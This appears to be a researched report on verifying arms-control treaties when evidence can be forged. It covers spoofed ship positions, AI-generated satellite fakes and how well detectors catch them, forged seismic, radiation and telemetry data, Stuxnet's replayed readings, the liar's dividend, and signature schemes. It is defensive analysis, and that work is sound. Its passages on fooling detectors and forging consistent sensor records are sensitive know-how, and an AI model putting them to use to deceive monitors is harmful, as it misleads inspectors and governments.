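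The signal might also reveal which transmitter sent it, because each one's electronics distort it slightly differently. Abdul Razak and colleagues recorded ships in the Bosphorus over 13 days and trained a neural network to recognise these distortions. For each new message *t*, they calculated *p*ₜ, the share of known ships' genuine messages that looked even less typical, and updated a running score:

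*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + ln(0.095/*p*ₜ))

An ordinary message with *p* = 0.5 lowers the score by about 1.7. A message more unusual than 99 per cent of genuine ones raises it by about 2.3, so 17 in a row would take it from zero to above the alarm level of roughly 37. At least ten days after learning the known ships, the system caught 88.8 per cent of unknown transmitters within 50 messages, or a few minutes of traffic, and raised false alarms for 5.3 per cent of genuine ones. If one ship in 100 were an impostor, only about one alarm in seven would be correct, which is good enough to choose ships for a closer look but not to accuse them. The team did not test an impostor that copies another transmitter's distortions, and the system would not detect a tanker that sends a false position from its own transmitter.

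Port records are the natural way to check a claimed port call. A harbour master at Khor al Zubair could say which tankers had been at the berth, and cargo papers and photographs can confirm it. This takes little effort if the port cooperates, but a port that profits from the trade may not. Ports will also have no record of oil pumped from one tanker to another at sea.

Comparing several tracking websites adds little to these checks, because the sites often share data and are therefore likely to have the same errors. The imaginary yachts spread from one public site to other providers in this way.

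### Who is fooled, and for how long

False positions mostly deceive people who are too far away to see the ship. Insurance Journal's *Shadowy Russian Oil Trade Employs Fake Coordinates and Tanker Tricks* (2023) reported that in September 2023 two tankers lay side by side off southern Greece, one pumping oil into the other, while tracking systems placed them more than four miles away. Anyone on a passing boat could have seen where they really were. Raymaker and colleagues likewise think tankers aim their false positions at regulators and commodity trackers, because people in port can see the ship. The false warship tracks did not affect collision avoidance between real ships.

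The people best placed to notice a false position often have little reason to report it, while those who care most about it rely on pooled data. A monitoring regime could reward ships for reporting neighbours that broadcast false positions, but this would also encourage false reports.

Detecting a falsehood doesn't stop it if nobody acts on the finding. Analysts exposed false flags for years, but falsely flagged tankers kept loading Russian oil. In mid-June 2026 the British Navy seized the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel, alleging that it was falsely flying the flag of Cameroon. Maritime law gives navies more scope to board a ship that has no valid flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) reports that in early September the analysis company Windward said no falsely flagged tanker had loaded Russian oil for two months.

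The trade continued after the seizure. More than 80 ships switched to the Russian flag between July and September, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026), which made their flags genuine and the ships riskier to seize. The Pirop was broadcasting from two places at once ten weeks after the Smyrtos was caught.

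## What has generative AI faked so far?

AI-generated satellite images, like false ship positions, have so far mostly fooled people who cannot see the real thing for themselves. Fakes aimed at the public are common and well documented. There is less evidence of fakes misleading open-source analysts, who investigate governments using publicly available images and data, and the clearest examples were made with older editing methods. There seems to be no public case of anyone using generative AI to feed false data into the sensors a state uses to monitor a rival. A successful attempt might stay secret, though, because the victim might not notice it or might not want to admit it.

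### From Tacoma to the Gulf

In 2021 Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and his colleagues showed how AI could falsify satellite images of a real city. According to GIJN's *Deepfake Geography*, their software learned how Seattle and Beijing look from above, then applied each city's appearance to a street map of Tacoma, a city near Seattle. The fakes kept Tacoma's road network, but the Beijing version had tall buildings that cast dark shadows. An untrained viewer might have blamed the odd colours on poor image quality. The method could change how a neighbourhood looked, but a forger could not simply request a specific scene, such as a burning airbase.

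In a 2023 talk, *Deepfake Geospatial Information*, Alexander Glaser, who helped invent the zero-knowledge test for warheads, listed "few known examples" of malicious use. But he and his colleagues could already make a picture of a nuclear power plant that did not exist by laying out the site with video game software and having an image generator fill in realistic detail.

Forgers had faked images without AI before then. In 2014 Russian state television showed a fabricated image of a fighter jet firing at flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) also describes doctored images that exaggerated the damage from fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

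AI fakes became much more common after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images of an American radar in Qatar that it said was completely destroyed. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported that somebody had used AI to alter a year-old Google Earth image of a different American base, in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in exactly the same positions in the real image and the fake, but the fake still got millions of views.

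Real satellite images later showed that the Bahrain base had been damaged, though not in the way the fake showed, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Exposing a fake image therefore does not prove that nothing happened.

The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* cites an analysis by the company Cyabra, which found that most such fakes favoured Iran. The newspaper's count covers fakes of every kind, including explosions in Tel Aviv that never happened and a burning American aircraft carrier, so it does not show how many imitated satellite images. It also leaves out any fakes the newspaper missed.

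Russia has used AI-generated videos to claim Ukrainian territory it had not seized, as Bern found in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026). Such videos could mislead analysts as well as the public, because many analysts map the front line partly from footage soldiers post.

Some fakes have reached newsrooms through suppliers they trusted. The German magazine Der Spiegel removed several pictures from its Iran coverage because they were very likely AI-generated. The pictures came from an agency called SalamPix and passed through a French agency into German image databases, where other newsrooms also found them. Social media accounts have also posed as open-source analysts and presented AI-generated satellite images as their findings.

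Some AI-altered images are only partly fake. On the first day of the war, the Chinese company MizarVision posted a colour image of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, the American satellite company Vantor recognised it as its own picture, which MizarVision had coloured with AI. The fire was real, but the satellite that took the picture records only in black and white, so the colours were not evidence of anything at the scene.

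### When the real images disappear

The surest way to expose a fake satellite image is to find a real one of the same place. After militants attacked the airport at Niamey, Niger, on 29 January 2026, a picture circulated that appeared to show the main terminal on fire. Vantor had photographed the airport that day. Its staff compared the two images and found that somebody had used AI to add the smoke and flames, and that the picture showed a different airport.

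This became much harder during the war with Iran. In March, Planet Labs, an American company with the world's largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, lengthened its delay on detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks. Vantor blocked images of American and allied bases. Both companies said they were not acting on government orders. But on 4 April, Planet said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters.

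SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its images of the Middle East. But in November the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported on 2 December that American officials fear Iran uses the images to target US bases precisely.

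That fear is reasonable, but a two-week delay also lets a fake spread for two weeks before new commercial images are available to check it. The delay would make little difference to Westland's government, which has its own satellites, but it would matter to journalists, smaller countries and anyone Westland hoped to convince. Morić and Korda suggested that governments could support accusations with commercial images instead of secret ones. This year's events show that this approach depends on companies that one government can influence all at once. Analysts who normally compare several American suppliers may then lose access to all of them and have to turn to European or Chinese images.

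### An image generator inside the map

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth, which many open-source analysts use as their reference for what a place looks like. Users could zoom in on a place, tap "create image" and type a description, as Horowitz explained in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* (2026). His suggestions included a view of Pompeii before the eruption and a cabin on an empty lakeside plot.

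NPR used the tool to make images of a flooded US Capitol and of Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, on fire. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists used it to add a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked for images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and the tool blocked none of his requests. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July while it worked on stronger safeguards.

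Google's satellite image editor made it easy to produce fakes in the style of Google Earth. But Google pointed out that the generated images carried a watermark and did not appear on the map other users saw, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026).

A more worrying possibility is that somebody might alter the map. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) warns that a government could ask a mapping company under its influence to retouch its images of a new missile silo so that the silo no longer looked suspicious. This would not fool a rival's military intelligence, but it could badly mislead analysts who rely on public maps.

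Cruder edits of overhead images already exist. In 2013 Hans Kristensen of the Federation bought an aerial image of Volkel, an air base in the Netherlands, in which trees, fields and invented roads had replaced a weapons storage area. This year, the Russian service Yandex Maps showed copied squares of forest over a Russian military site near St Petersburg. Strick noticed the repeated patches and found the buildings in other companies' images. He thinks an edit made with generative AI might have been harder to spot.

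Visible censorship often defeats its own purpose. Yandex once blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, which revealed their locations to anyone who looked. A seamless edit would not draw attention to the sites.

Making such edits well still takes some care. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues made 30 altered satellite images for testing detectors in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026). For the realistic ones, they chose each object's location by hand and made sure it was the right size in metres. A government with one silo to hide could easily do this work. But it would have to repeat the edit whenever the company updated the map, and it could not edit the maps of companies abroad.

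### Checking a suspicious image

Analysts can start by looking for a watermark. Google's image generators add an invisible pattern called SynthID, which Google's software can detect. The AFP news agency found this watermark in a fake image that supposedly showed an air strike on the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran. Google's chief executive said in May that OpenAI and two other companies had adopted SynthID, according to The National (2026).

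A watermark shows that a particular kind of AI tool made or altered an image, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that the image is authentic, because a state could use a generator that doesn't add watermarks. Glaser argued in 2023 that marking synthetic images is easy but leaves some of the main problems unsolved, and that it would be better to mark authentic images. Provenance records apply the same idea by documenting which device made an image and what happened to it afterwards.

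The claimed source of an image is often easier to check than its pixels. Satellite operators and hobbyists track where satellites are, so if an image supposedly comes from a particular satellite at 10:32, an analyst can calculate whether it could have seen the place then. The date, time and location also determine the height of the sun. On level ground, an object of height *h* casts a shadow of length

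*L* = *h* / tan α

where α is the angle of the sun above the horizon. Suppose an image shows a new 10-metre building in Eastland at a time when the sun stood at 60 degrees. Its shadow should be about 5.8 metres long. A shadow of 17 metres would mean that the sun was at only 30 degrees, so either the time or the building is false.

These checks are good at catching wholly invented scenes but less useful when the forger starts with a genuine image, as in the Bahrain case, because the satellite really was overhead and most of the shadows are right. The analyst then has to notice the altered part or find another image. Companies such as Ursa Space Systems compare optical images with radar images and ship-tracking data for this purpose. A forger who changes one company's image can't change those held by other companies, but these help only if they show the same place at about the same time.

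### How well software spots fakes

Detection software looks for traces that generators leave, such as repeated textures, mismatched shadows or unnatural patterns in fine detail. Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, trained two types of neural network on more than 130,000 real and fake satellite images. The type that can compare distant parts of an image classified 95.11 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 87.02 per cent for the type that concentrates on small areas.

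The fakes in this test came from older types of generator, and the networks had trained on images from the same collections. The weaker network also sometimes mistook real images of deserts and cloudy seas for fakes because they had little detail. Errors on desert images would be a problem for a treaty monitor, since deserts are a good place to build silos.

Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, collected real images from six sources and fakes from eight recent generators, then tested five detectors on images unlike those in the detectors' training data. The two best detectors were right 99 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of image. Their accuracy fell to 89 and 85 per cent when the fakes came from new generators, and to 81 and 82 per cent when the real images also came from new sources.

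Training on older fakes barely helped with detecting the new ones. One detector trained on fakes from Zhao's 2021 study scored 100 per cent on those fakes but only 48 per cent on the new collection, where guessing would score 50.

The averages also hide large differences between generators. Four of the five detectors missed fewer than 4 per cent of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a general-purpose generator. But all five missed between 42 and 70 per cent of those from RSPaint, which alters existing satellite images and is closer to what a state hiding a silo would want.

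Suppose Westland uses one of the two best detectors to screen 10,000 public images, of which 100 are fakes. On unfamiliar material, the detector recognised 72 per cent of fakes and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of real images. At those rates, Westland would catch 72 fakes but flag about 690 real images, so only about one flagged image in eleven would be a fake. Westland could use the detector to decide which images to check further, but not to reject evidence.

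Software can also try to find the altered part of an image. Arndt and colleagues scored this with

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of flagged pixels that somebody really altered and *R* is the share of altered pixels that the software flagged. A perfect score is 1. A program that scored 0.951 on the collection it had trained on scored 0.266 on the new one. That is roughly what a program would get if it found half the altered pixels but was right about only 18 per cent of those it flagged. After training on the new collection, it reached 0.795.

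Even these results may overstate how well the detectors work, because nobody in the tests adjusted the fakes to get past them. Zhao told SpaceNews that he expects generators to keep overtaking detectors, and that methods based on visual traces will become less reliable as fakes improve. On this evidence, a monitor should put more effort into obtaining a second image than into examining the first.

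### Radar, tremors, radiation and rocket data

Both detection studies used ordinary colour images, and Yerzhanuly left radar to future work. Treaty monitors also rely on radar satellites, seismometers, radiation detectors and telemetry. A forged record from any of these has to be consistent with the physics of its instrument and with what other instruments recorded, including some that the forger may not control.

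Consider a forged building that has to appear in both optical and radar images. A radar satellite looks down at an angle θ from the vertical, and on level ground an object of height *h* hides a strip behind it of length

*h* tan θ

If the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon and the radar's incidence angle θ is 35 degrees, a 10-metre building should cast an optical shadow of about 12 metres, pointing away from the sun, and a radar shadow of 7 metres, pointing away from the satellite. If a forger got one of these lengths wrong, the two shadows would imply different heights for the same building.

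Researchers have trained generators to make artificial radar images, largely to give recognition software more examples of vehicles and ships. Most of these reproduce only the brightness of the radar echo, which might be enough to fool a person looking at a picture but not an analyst comparing the echo's phase between passes. Phase is harder to fake than brightness because a forged image has to match the images taken before and after it. Undisturbed ground should match closely but not perfectly, because every measurement contains some noise, so a forger who copies the ground from last week's image will produce too close a match.

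Seismic data have to be consistent across distance. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast P waves and slower S waves, so the gap Δ*t* between their arrivals reveals how far away the source is:

*d* = Δ*t* / (1/*v*S − 1/*v*P)

P waves typically travel through the Earth's crust at 6 kilometres per second and S waves at 3.5, so each second between their arrivals adds about 8.4 kilometres to the distance from the source. A gap of 20 seconds means the source is about 168 kilometres away. To fake an explosion, a forger would have to give every station a gap and an arrival time consistent with the same place and moment.

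SeismoGen, a generator published in 2021, learned from real seismic recordings to produce artificial ones for training earthquake detectors. Imitating one station's recording convincingly is much easier than imitating a network's. A host country could not hide a nuclear test by sending artificial recordings of quiet ground from its own stations, because stations abroad would still record the shaking.

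Individual radiation readings may be the easiest of these to forge. Physicists have long had programs, such as Geant4, that calculate what a detector would record from a given source, so a forger hardly needs generative AI. The forged readings do have to vary randomly, as real ones would. In Vavrek and colleagues' comparison test, a host that sent the same spectrum twice would score 0 instead of about 1. But any competent programmer could add the right amount of variation.

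Forging a series of radiation readings is harder, because radioactive materials decay at known rates. Monitors look for xenon-135 and xenon-133 after a nuclear test, and these have half-lives of about 9 hours and 5 days. If no new xenon forms, the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 should fall to about 3 per cent of its starting value in two days. Forged samples from two places downwind would have to show the drop expected for the time the wind took to travel between them.

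A host that hands over telemetry from its own missile tests might want to make the payload look lighter than it was. Suppose the missile weighs 10 tonnes late in its flight and its engine pushes with 400 kilonewtons. Ignoring gravity and the fuel it burns, it accelerates at 400/10 = 40 metres per second squared. For the payload to look 0.2 tonnes lighter, the telemetry would have to show 400/9.8, or about 40.8. After a minute, the missile in the forged telemetry would be about 1.5 kilometres ahead of the one the monitor's radar had tracked.

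A cleverer forger would leave the acceleration figure unchanged and claim that the engine was 2 per cent weaker. Radar would not expose this, but the same type of engine should then seem 2 per cent weaker on every other flight. Programs that generate artificial machine data can imitate how readings usually move together, which would help the forger fill in small details such as vibration. The forger would still have to work out the main figures.

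### False data in a state's own system

Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this kind, did not need generative AI. It was a malicious program, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The German security specialist Ralph Langner found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the machines. The replayed readings went to the plant's own control system, not to a treaty monitor, but the same method would suit a host that wanted to hide something from a sensor on its territory.

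A generator could improve on a replayed loop of recorded readings by producing weeks of normal-looking readings that never repeat. The forger would still need a way into the data, as Stuxnet's makers did. If the sensor signs its readings, the forger would have to get the signing key or deceive the sensor itself. Kortz and colleagues came closest to deceiving the sensor when they used learned models to help forge radio measurements in ordinary rooms, but this was an experiment, not an attack on a monitor.

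The danger of faked readings is greatest at a site where the host runs every instrument, because the host could generate a single false history and derive all the readings from it. The camera would show a quiet road, the weight sensor under it would register no trucks, and the radiation detector would report only background. Their agreement would not confirm the readings, because they would all share the same false source. One sensor that the host cannot reach, such as a radar satellite that detects fresh tyre tracks, could contradict all of them.

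## What if the evidence of a violation is forged, or is called a forgery?

Suppose Westland's radar satellite detects fresh tyre tracks outside a bunker on a night when none of Eastland's own instruments recorded anything. Westland shows the image to other governments, and Eastland replies that Westland made it on a computer. Either could be lying, because a monitor can fabricate evidence against a rival and a guilty host can call real evidence fake.

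Under an imposed regime, an inspectorate or the Security Council would have to decide whom to believe. Eastland and Westland have no such body, and few other governments could check the image themselves. The Arms Control Association notes that many countries lack the resources to monitor agreements and have to rely on the organisation that implements the treaty, but a purely reciprocal treaty may not have one.

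### False accusations

In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA copies of letters about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One of them, dated October 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the IAEA told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. They had reached the American government through Italy, and nobody has shown that it forged them. A monitor can therefore pass on a forgery without having made it.

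This forgery was crude, and the body that exposed it had no stake in the dispute. A better forgery might have taken much longer to expose in a dispute with no neutral examiner.

A false accusation can also damage true ones that come later. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, held up a photograph of a bomber with Cuban markings as evidence that defectors from Cuba's air force had attacked its airfields. He did not know that the CIA had painted the aircraft to look Cuban. Eighteen months later he showed the Security Council genuine photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, brought up the earlier picture and refused to look at the new ones.

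### The liar's dividend

Zorin was using what people now call the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty party gains when it can dismiss true evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron (2019) introduced the term in *Deep Fakes*, where they argued that convincing fakes make it easier for liars to avoid accountability for things that really happened. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, tried this in 2017 when he answered an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days."

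Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether calling a real scandal fake helps a politician. They ran five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four former politicians. In most of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely called the story fake. One version of the false claim stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

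When participants had read about the scandal, the false claims raised support for the politician by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, which political psychologists consider a medium effect. In the first experiment, the share who would not support him or her fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. Video was much harder to dismiss, and a false claim clearly raised support in only one of four comparisons.

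Schiff and colleagues also compared the claim of fakery with a plain denial. The claim did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Deepfakes may therefore help liars less than the theory suggests. In another experiment, a fact-check could wipe out the gain.

Attitudes to video may have changed since then. In an early 2024 experiment reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim but 3.0 after the apology.

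That is a large difference, but an apology confirms the scandal, so some of it probably comes from the damage done by confessing. Participants' belief that somebody had manipulated the video accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. Many seem to have viewed a politician who denied everything more favorably, whether or not they doubted the footage.

Warning people about fakes can also make genuine evidence less believable. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of 897 Canadian adults short videos about what AI generators can do. Those who watched became more likely to call news false but no better at telling true news from false.

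The participants in these experiments were ordinary people judging politicians or news, not governments judging a treaty violation. Westland's government would be unlikely to doubt its own satellite because of Eastland's denial. The dividend would come from third parties, such as an ally of Eastland that wants an excuse to do nothing. A radar image might also be easier to dismiss than ordinary video, because most people cannot interpret it and must rely on an analyst to say what it shows.

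### Who could have signed it?

Eastland's denial would be less plausible if the evidence came from a sensor both sides had agreed on. But a signature on the data convinces a third party only if the accuser could not have produced the signature alone.

Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes how this problem arose with the seismic stations that Sandia designed to check a proposed ban on nuclear tests. Nobody had published a public-key method by 1972, so the designers had to use the older single-key kind. As a compromise, the monitor would keep the key secret while the station was using it, then give it to the host, which could check that the code had not concealed a message. Both sides would then have the key, so either could have written any incriminating record that Westland showed to a neutral government.

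Public-key signatures solved only half of this problem. Westland could install a signing key that only it knew and give everyone else the key for checking. Eastland could no longer forge a record, but Westland still could, so Eastland could call any incriminating record a forgery. Simmons considered this good enough if the monitor meant to respond on its own, for example by leaving the treaty, but it would not be enough if the monitor had to persuade the United Nations.

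How much a neutral government learns depends on how likely the accuser is to forge. Let *p* be the chance, in its view, that Eastland has cheated, and *f* the chance that Westland would produce a false record if Eastland were innocent. If Westland would always produce a true record of real cheating, the chance after seeing the record is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose *p* is 30 per cent. If Westland would certainly forge a record, the chance stays at 30 per cent and the neutral government has learned nothing. If Westland would do so half the time, the chance rises to 46 per cent. If forgery is so difficult that *f* is only 1 per cent, the chance rises to 98 per cent.

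Simmons's solution, which he set out in 1988, makes forgery difficult by chaining together separate signing devices. Suppose that Eastland and Westland bring in a neutral state, Northland:

1. Each of the three builds its own signing device, with a private key that only it knows, and gives the other two the key for checking.
2. They place the three devices beside the sensor, inside the same protected enclosure.
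3. Westland's device signs each reading, Eastland's signs the result, and Northland's signs that.
4. Anyone with the three checking keys can remove the layers one by one and read the data. A record counts only if all three signatures are valid.

If Westland invents a record, the record will lack two of the three signatures. Eastland can try to disown a true record by publishing its own private key and claiming that anybody might have signed, but nobody else could have produced the signatures of both Westland and Northland. The third device matters because, with only two, Eastland could publish its key and Westland could then produce both signatures.

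If Eastland and Northland conspired, they still could not forge Westland's signature, so they could not deceive Westland with a false record. But they could publish both their keys, and then Westland would know that a true record was authentic but be unable to prove it. At worst, Westland would be no better off than if it had used only its own key. According to *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, only a conspiracy of all the participants could produce an undetectable forgery, and each participant has to trust only the part it contributed.

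The three states can also use different signature schemes, so a mathematical breakthrough against one scheme would not expose the whole chain. They would still have to deal with the hidden channel in signatures. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed closing it by having the host alter the messages at random in transit. Because every device has to work, any of the three states could still block the sensor's data by making its own device fail, though it could not falsify the data.

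### When many states compare reports

With more than two parties, a liar can also tell different parties different things. Suppose Northland runs a seismic station and reports what it records to Eastland and Westland, which then compare what they received. They want to guarantee that honest states always end up with the same version of a report and that, if the reporting state is honest, this version is the one it sent.

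*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies this problem for computers with faulty components, using the analogy of an army with traitors among its generals. It proves that three parties cannot have both guarantees if one may be lying and they exchange only unsigned messages.

Suppose Northland tells Westland "explosion", but Eastland says that Northland told it "quiet". Eastland may be lying about an honest report, in which case Westland should record an explosion. Or Northland may have told them different things. Westland receives the same messages either way, so it has to record an explosion in both cases. But if Northland did tell Eastland "quiet", Eastland has to record "quiet" by the same reasoning, and the two honest states end up with contradictory records.

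A fourth state, Southland, solves the problem. Eastland, Westland and Southland tell each other what Northland told them, and each accepts the majority version. If Eastland is the only liar, Westland and Southland each have two true versions and one false one. If Northland is the liar, the other three end up with the same set of conflicting stories, so they reach the same result.

In general, *n* parties can cope with *m* liars only if

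*n* > 3*m*

so two liars require at least seven parties. The world's nine nuclear-armed states could therefore tolerate two liars but not three. The method also takes a lot of traffic. With seven states and two possible liars, a single report could require up to 120 messages.

Signatures remove this limit, so the method works for any number of liars. Eastland can no longer invent a statement by Northland, because it would need Northland's signature. If Northland signs "explosion" for one state and "quiet" for another, those states can compare the two reports and catch the contradiction. The honest states can then follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as discarding the report.

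The proofs depend on several assumptions:

- Every message that a party sends arrives unaltered.
- The recipient knows who sent it.
- The recipient can tell when a message is missing.
- For the signed version, nobody can forge an honest party's signature, and anyone can check it.

The basic methods also assume that every party can contact every other directly. With signatures, each honest party only needs to be linked to the rest by a chain of honest parties.

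Detecting a missing message requires a deadline and clocks that roughly agree. If the exchange starts at time *T*₀, a message takes at most μ to prepare and deliver, and clocks differ by at most τ, then a party has to wait for a message with *k* signatures until

*T*₀ + *k*(μ + τ)

If governments allow a day for each step, a message with three signatures could take just over three days. That delay may be acceptable for a question about silos but not for a warning of attack.

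None of this makes the original report true. If Northland records an explosion, signs "quiet" and sends that same report to everybody, the others will agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a bad input, and they recommend several separate input devices where the input is important. For a test ban, these would be seismometers in different countries.

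### Signing at the moment of capture

Provenance records apply signatures to ordinary photographs by storing signed information about which device took a picture, when, and what somebody changed afterwards. The camera, like the one at Eastland's factory gate, signs each picture as it takes it. If an editor then crops the picture, the editing software adds a signed entry to the record. A viewer's software can check the entries and detect unrecorded changes.

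Several companies have built such cameras to a common standard called C2PA. Leica sold the first in 2023, Sony, Nikon and Canon added the feature to some models, and Google put it in its Pixel 10 phones in 2025. But in September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken.

Coverage is still patchy in 2026, because most cameras in use are older than these models and many websites strip the records from uploaded pictures. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of forgery. The doctored pictures of American bases during the Iran war would have lacked a valid record of their origin, but so would most genuine pictures of the war.

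Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Systems and methods for verification and authentication of remote sensing imagery* describes a chip for satellites that connects directly to the image sensor. The chip signs each image before any other equipment can change it, and later users can check whether the image still matches the signature. The patent doesn't show that any satellite carries the chip.

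Signing in orbit would protect Westland's images from tampering on their way to the analyst. It would do less to convince Eastland's allies, because Westland built the satellite and could have kept a copy of the key. Simmons found the same problem on the ground. Westland could let two other states put their own signing chips on the satellite, though it probably wouldn't allow this on a spy satellite. It could also point to signed images from commercial satellites owned by companies in several countries, because forging all of those images would be almost as hard for one government.

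Like the factory camera's signatures, a provenance record does not show whether the scene was real. It could make a decoy, such as an inflatable missile in an empty silo, more convincing if viewers assume that a picture with a verified source shows a real event. Westland could also stage a violation, for example by building a copy of one of Eastland's silos in its own desert and photographing twelve supposed Eastland launchers with a camera that signs its pictures. A reliable record of the camera's location would make that harder, but most cameras get their location from satellite navigation signals, which a forger can fake.

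### Evidence too secret to show

A government may have conclusive proof but decline to publish it, to avoid revealing what its satellites can see or which telephone lines it is tapping.

The United States faced this problem on 3 February 2022, when it accused Russia of planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman declined to provide more, citing the need to protect intelligence sources. Russia invaded three weeks later, which confirmed the wider warning of an invasion but did not prove that it had planned the film. The announcement may have stopped the film, or the intelligence may have been wrong, and outsiders still have little basis for deciding which.

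Such secrecy helps a monitor hide that it invented a violation, but it also lets a guilty host say that the monitor is withholding proof because there isn't any. Westland could show the evidence privately to a few trusted governments, but Eastland's friends might not accept those governments' word.

Westland would often do better to use the secret source only to decide where to look, and get the proof another way. American satellites and UN inspectors exposed Iraq's calutron trucks in this way. Westland could order a commercial image of the bunker or use one of its agreed visits to go there. If the inspectors went straight to one bunker out of fifty, Eastland might guess that Westland had a tip-off, so the inspectors should visit a few others too.

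## Does AI help the side that hides or the side that looks?

Westland has to find evidence before anyone can argue about whether it is genuine. AI could help Westland search for a hidden launcher, but it could also help Eastland hide one. A small model gives a rough estimate of how much each kind of help would matter.

### Looks, decoys and deterrence

Suppose Eastland has hidden a launcher, and each satellite pass has a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. If the passes are independent, the chance that 30 of them all fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. But Eastland may have a disguise that defeats every pass, such as a factory building over the launcher. If *p* is the chance of detection per look, *n* is the number of looks and *c* is the chance of a common failure like this one, the chance of missing the launcher is

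*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *c* is 20 per cent, Westland misses the launcher about 23 per cent of the time. Even a thousand looks would only reduce that to 20 per cent.

Decoys cause a different problem by triggering false alarms. Suppose Eastland has 20 real launchers and 80 decoys, and Westland's software flags 90 per cent of each, or 18 launchers and 72 decoys. Only 20 per cent of its alarms are right, which is no better than picking objects at random. If it still flags 18 launchers but only 10 per cent of the decoys, the false alarms fall to eight and 69 per cent of its alarms are right. Getting better at detecting objects is not enough to achieve this, because the software has to tell launchers from decoys.

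How much detection is enough depends on what Eastland stands to win and lose. Let *g* be its gain from cheating if Westland misses it, *b* the cost if Westland catches it, and *D* the chance of detection. Cheating does not pay if

*D* > *g* / (*g* + *b*)

This leaves out much of Coe and Vaynman's model, such as the chance that the secret programme fails. If the gain from cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, Westland needs a detection chance above 50 per cent to deter cheating. With 30 independent looks, cheating pays only if the gain is more than about 23 times the loss. If a common failure could affect all 30 looks, cheating pays once the gain is a little over three times the loss.

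"Detection" here means that Westland is sure enough to act. If it also punishes an honest Eastland by mistake with probability *F*, honesty becomes less attractive and the condition changes to

*D* > (*g* + *Fb*) / (*g* + *b*)

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from punishment, a 20 per cent chance of being punished falsely raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 50 to 60 per cent. Decoys that lead to false punishment can therefore weaken deterrence even if Westland finds every real launcher.

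### More looks at the same ground

Westland can afford to photograph a target far more often than it could a generation ago. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare two generations of commercial satellites. The French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s cost $200 million each to build and had a resolution of 10 metres. Planet Labs' SkySats cost less than $5 million each and have a resolution of half a metre. Two SPOT satellites could photograph a target once a day, while 21 SkySats can do so six times a day on average.

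These looks are not independent, however, because a week of cloud would spoil 42 SkySat visits in a row. Optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they have about 30 per cent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the hourly weather in 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

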